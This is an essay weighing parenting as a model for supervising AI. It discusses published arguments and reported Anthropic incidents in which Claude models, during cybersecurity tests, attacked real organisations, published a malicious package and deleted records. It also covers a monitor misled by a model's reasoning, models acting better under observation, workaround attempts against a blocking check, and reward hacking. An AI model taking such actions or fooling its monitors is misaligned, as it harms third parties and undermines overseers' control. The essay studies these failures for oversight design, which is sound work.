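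In a sense these users checked Tay more thoroughly than Microsoft had, since they found a weakness that its tests had missed, but they did it for fun and in public. A teenage persona may have invited this in a way that a toddler's would not. In the ratings that accompanied the toddler experiment, an "inexperienced teenager" scored much lower for warmth than a toddler, and people may feel freer to provoke someone who seems cheeky than someone who seems helpless.

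Tay's persona is only one possible explanation for its failure. Anyone could talk to Tay, it would repeat phrases on request, and users who got a shocking reply could share it with an audience on Twitter. Microsoft's Chinese chatbot Xiaoice also had the persona of a teenage girl, and it had already talked with tens of millions of people without a comparable disaster.

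## Whether raising a child is a good model for supervising AI

Tay's persona was a marketing choice, but some researchers seriously argue that people should oversee AI as parents oversee children, with strict rules at first and more freedom later. Starting with strict rules is sound advice. The approach is weaker on when to relax them, because an AI can become much more capable without becoming safer. Its supporters rely mostly on argument rather than on measurements of how closely people check AI systems.

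### From Turing's child machine to staged autonomy

Alan Turing (1950) proposed the original "child machine" to save work. He estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could do well in his imitation game, even if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a simpler program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He had tried this on a small scale, but thought his teaching method "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a success.

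Turing also saw that such a machine would be hard to supervise, because its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it and could predict its behaviour only to some extent. He thought rewards and punishments could be only part of its education, because they convey so little information.

Rewards can also backfire with both children and machines. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes an economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet. She began force-feeding the boy water. In a boat-racing game, an AI that earned points for collecting items learned to circle a harbour where the items kept reappearing, and never finished the race. Christian adds that parents use incentives as a short-term tactic, whereas the AI in such a game has nothing else to guide it.

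In *Raising AI*, Chirag Shah (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, uses parenting as a model for supervising AI. He argues that we can't program an AI's values directly, fully inspect its reasoning or control it permanently, and that parents have always faced the same difficulties. He proposes giving AI autonomy in three stages. During "conformity", the AI follows strict rules while its abilities are narrow. "Consultation" adds explanation and negotiation as its abilities broaden. "Collaboration" is a partnership with a system that has surpassed people in some areas. The book includes a nine-year plan for reaching that point.

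Shah rejects the two usual alternatives, containing AI and releasing it openly. He argues that containment works only until AI finds ways around the limits, as a toddler stays put only until it learns to walk, and that open release lets many people look for errors, but finding errors doesn't give a system good values. UW iSchool's *In 'Raising AI,' professor draws parallels from parenthood* (2026) traces the idea of raising AI to his experience with his own children. He decided almost everything for them when they were small, but expected to lose that control as they grew up.

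He does not claim that AI is a child, is conscious or has rights. "I'm borrowing the method, not the sentiment," he writes, and he calls parenting the most demanding form of oversight humans have ever practised. This distinction answers much of the worry about childlike framings, since affection and presumed harmlessness belong to the sentiment. But readers may not keep the two apart, and a manager who remembers only the title could absorb the sentiment without learning the method.

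### Who is raising whom?

*An Excerpt from Raising AI*, from De Kai's 2025 book that shares Shah's title, treats everyone as a parent of AI. He mostly means the systems that select what people see on YouTube, Reddit and Instagram. These systems learn from their users, so he asks people to act as role models and to remember that "we are the training data".

The comparison to raising a child suits recommendation systems fairly well, because what people watch affects what the systems recommend. But it asks users to supervise their own behaviour, and they can't inspect the system or change its goal. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts the framing but argues that De Kai is wrong about who the parents are. If all eight billion people are parents, no one in particular has to check the systems. The companies are better candidates, because they choose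 the goal and can switch the system off.

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has used two comparisons that lead to very different kinds of supervision. In one, reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025), he warns that humanity is like the owner of a "really cute tiger cub", who should worry unless they can be very sure that it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Shah treats growth as a reason to loosen control, but a tiger cub becomes more dangerous as it grows, so its owner has to decide while it is still small whether to keep it.

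Hinton has also compared AI to a mother and humans to her baby. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts", because a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother".

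Treating AI as the mother and people as the baby gives up much of human oversight. A baby can cry for attention, but it can't check its mother's decisions or replace her. Caregivers also have to refuse requests and physically step in, as Christian notes, so an AI mother would sometimes overrule the people it cared for. Everything would depend on getting the AI's maternal instinct right in advance. Hinton doesn't seem to be relying on this alone, since he has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

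### Where the comparison breaks down

Parenting works partly because children are born ready to respond to it. Christian describes research by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-old children saw an adult reaching for an object or struggling with a door and helped without being asked. A machine has no such inborn readiness, so how it responds to kindness or correction depends on how its developers built and trained it.

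Developers usually train a language model on a large, disorderly collection of text and teach it how to behave afterwards. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting that text as the experiences of a single "I", who might learn about forestry from a kind grandfather and study simple definitions of honesty before difficult ethical dilemmas. They hope this would make the model's values hard to separate from its skills. The proposal is a sketch without results, and they accept that it may not be enough on its own. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) also recommends teaching values in stages, but warns that values learned this way may still fail under stress, as they can in people.

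"Raise it like a child" is also vague, because parents disagree about how to raise children. A strict parent would give an AI agent much less access than a permissive one would. *Theories of Parenting and their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that AI researchers who mention parenting rarely examine its many approaches.

Children change slowly, so a well-behaved ten-year-old usually still behaves well at eleven. AI developers, however, replace models within months, and a successor can behave worse. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic scored its Claude models from 1 (best) to 10 for biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justify what they are doing. Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4, its successor Mythos 5 about 4, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

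The setback was partly the result of a decision by the developer, Anthropic. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. Employees found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. A customer could not have told from the model's age or general ability which version they were getting.

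A parent also watches one child, or a few, while a popular model runs in many copies at once. If it handled a million tasks a day and did something harmful in one out of 100,000, it would take ten harmful actions daily. But copying lets developers replay a situation with changed conditions, which a parent can't do. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents and changed the evidence in front of them to see whether they would act differently.

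A parent is supposed to be stronger than the child, at least at first. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), discussing Christian's essay, describes how this imbalance would reverse once AI became more capable than people. People already depend on AI to help check AI. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

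An AI supervisor can also be persuaded by the model it monitors. Anthropic tested whether one of its Claude-based monitors would have caught Mythos 5 in the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

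Parents can judge a child's maturity from years of unguarded moments, but developers mostly see a model in tests. Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Its pre-release checks did not reveal misbehaviour as severe as that in the incidents.

### Do language models learn as children do?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how children learn, recommends caregiving as a model for AI but denies that today's language models are like children. *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas* argues that humans have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also revise them. Caregivers do this by passing on what earlier generations learned while giving children a protected place to experiment. Gopnik's proposal mainly concerns machines that can set their own goals,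 which she considered far off at the time.

Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", closer to printing or libraries than to a mind. In a talk that the John Templeton Foundation describes, she compared them to stone soup, the folktale in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers supply all the food. She said that four-year-olds are "incredibly good" at thinking of something new, while large models are "terrible" at it. On this view, regulation and clear liability matter more for language models than an upbringing does. She pointed out that even someone who opens a hot-dog stand has to follow many regulations.

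Some of the evidence for her contrast is quickly becoming outdated. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), which Gopnik co-wrote, describes language models as having "very limited" abilities to learn about cause and effect. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), which she also co-wrote, found stronger abilities. In its experiment, adults and six language models had to work out which of four objects could switch on a machine, and whether one of those objects was enough or all of them were needed together.

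In the harder case, where the machine needed all of them, 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests got everything right. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials, and the other models did so in 1 to 15. In its successful trials, GPT-5 used an average of about 10.4 tests, slightly fewer than successful adults (11.2) but more than the six best adults (8.5). OpenAI has since released stronger models.

The experiment measured causal learning, not trust or oversight, and no children took part, so it doesn't test Gopnik's claim about four-year-olds. A model also normally loses what it works out in such a session when the session ends. Still, Gopnik has said she would reconsider if a system explored the outside world by itself and changed what it thought as a result. One of the models in Anthropic's incidents did something similar for a few hours. It ran tests to find out whether the internet it had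 reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and later corrected itself.

Gopnik's argument is a good reason to doubt that language models would respond to an upbringing as children do, but a much weaker reason to expect little of them, because a system can do the work of an adult, or as much harm as one, without learning like a child.

### How much a "child" can do

Anthropic's four incidents make low expectations hard to defend. In each, a Claude model was taking a cybersecurity test that required it to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

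Mythos 5's run was the most serious. The model needed an email address, and tried to get money to pay for a phone number so it could register one. When that failed, it used a free disposable email service to open an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, where it published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to enter a security company's database.

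A supervisor who expects an AI to have a toddler's abilities might look for wrong answers, but would be unlikely to prepare for a system that spends a whole day finding new ways to reach its goal. Each step may also look trivial. Opening an email account, for example, is harmless in most jobs, and the supervisor can tell where it is leading only by looking at the whole sequence of steps.

### "It thought it was a game"

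Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents would also fit a child's mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which covered the three cases known at the time, described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. This belief appeared repeatedly in the models' written reasoning.

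By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. When it gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

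The company now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions or escape oversight, and no goals beyond the assigned task. The harm therefore did not require hidden intent, and an investigator who looked only for malice might have restored the models' access.

Even without concealment, the models were not fully candid. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. The findings also may not generalise far, because the testers had asked the models to carry out attacks, without the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. The company was also investigating its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR,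 which evaluates AI systems.

None of this refutes a careful version of the parenting model. Parents lock the medicine cabinet even when they don't think their toddler means any harm. It would be a mistake to leave it unlocked because the toddler has good intentions, and Shah's first stage avoids that mistake by imposing strict rules.

The incidents give less support to his argument that containment fails. The test environments were supposed to be cut off from the internet but weren't, so the models didn't overcome that barrier. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if it had been in place.

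Shah's stronger point is that a determined system finds ways around rules. His example is a military drone that supposedly attacked its operator's communication tower after its designers had forbidden it to kill the operator, but he concedes that this may have been a thought experiment. Anthropic has better evidence from rerunning parts of the incident with an automatic check that blocked dangerous actions. Mythos 5 often responded by trying a slightly different action, which the check also blocked. Its workarounds were simple, and Anthropic expects that the check would have stopped most of the behaviour, so a limit can be well worth having even if an AI tries to get around it.

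Formal rules have a different weakness. In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose combining an AI's upbringing with a program that compares possible actions against a ranked list of principles. For example, if protecting life ranks above telling the truth, the program selects lying when an attacker asks where someone is. But Drechsler and Plump warn that the program can't tell whether the description it receives of a situation is accurate. A rule against attacking real systems would not have stopped Mythos 5 if the program had relied on the model's own reasoning, which described those systems as simulated.

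### Growth or tested evidence?

Many countries require new drivers to reach a certain age and also pass a test. Age is a useful guide because millions of people have already grown up in broadly similar ways. No such population exists for AI, so a model's greater ability is weak evidence that it is ready for more freedom.

Greater ability can be a reason for more caution, because it raises the damage a failure could do. If an AI fails once in 100 tasks and each failure costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10 per task. If each failure of a more capable version could cost $100,000, its failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 10,000 to keep the expected loss the same.

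Showing that it has fallen that far takes a lot of testing. If an AI passes *n* independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly

3 / *n*.

The survey respondent would trust a dog with something new after 100 successes out of 100, but that record rules out only failure rates above about 3%. A 3% failure rate may be fine for sorting email. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure, and ruling out one above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Nobody could test a child that many times, but a developer can test a model that much by running many copies in parallel.

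The table compares the two ways of deciding how much autonomy to give.

| Situation | Autonomy by stage of growth | Autonomy by tested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New system with narrow abilities and no record | Strict limits | Strict limits |
| More capable system that has passed relevant tests | More freedom | More freedom in the tasks tested |
| More capable system that nobody has tested | More freedom | Strict limits |
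| System with the same abilities and a long clean record in one task | No change | More freedom in that task |
| Capable system that has just caused serious harm | Unclear, since it hasn't become less capable | Less freedom until the cause is known and fixed |

The two approaches give the same rule in the first two rows, where ability and evidence of safety go together. They differ most when a model is new and more capable, which is also when a company is most tempted to hand it more work.

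Some advocates of the parenting model would make an AI's freedom depend on its behaviour. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", which starts with strong guidance and gradually hands over decisions, first in limited areas, as AIs show they are cooperative. Humans would negotiate the steps with the AI and reduce its alignment over time, because the authors expect an advanced AI to rebel against permanent control. They admit that this involves considerable risks and needs testing. Researchers could check their prediction that AIs raised this way would deceive less and exploit fewer loopholes in their rewards.

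Evidence from current models gives little support for reducing alignment. When Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 on a wider range of alignment exercises, the resulting model's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This doesn't show how a far more advanced AI would react to control. But cooperation during a negotiation is also weak evidence of safety, because the AI would know what the people negotiating with it hoped to see.

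Testing also has limits, because passing a test is evidence only about similar situations. Anthropic, for example, had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within its permitted scope. Even a model that passes every test needs monitoring once it is in use, and its supervisors need to be able to take back the autonomy they have given it.

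Shah's three stages could work if a system had to pass tests for each new kind of access and could be moved back a stage. An accounting agent might then be at "collaboration" for drafting reports and still at "conformity" for payments. If it sent money to the wrong account, the firm could revoke its access to the bank the same day, regardless of its stage for other tasks.
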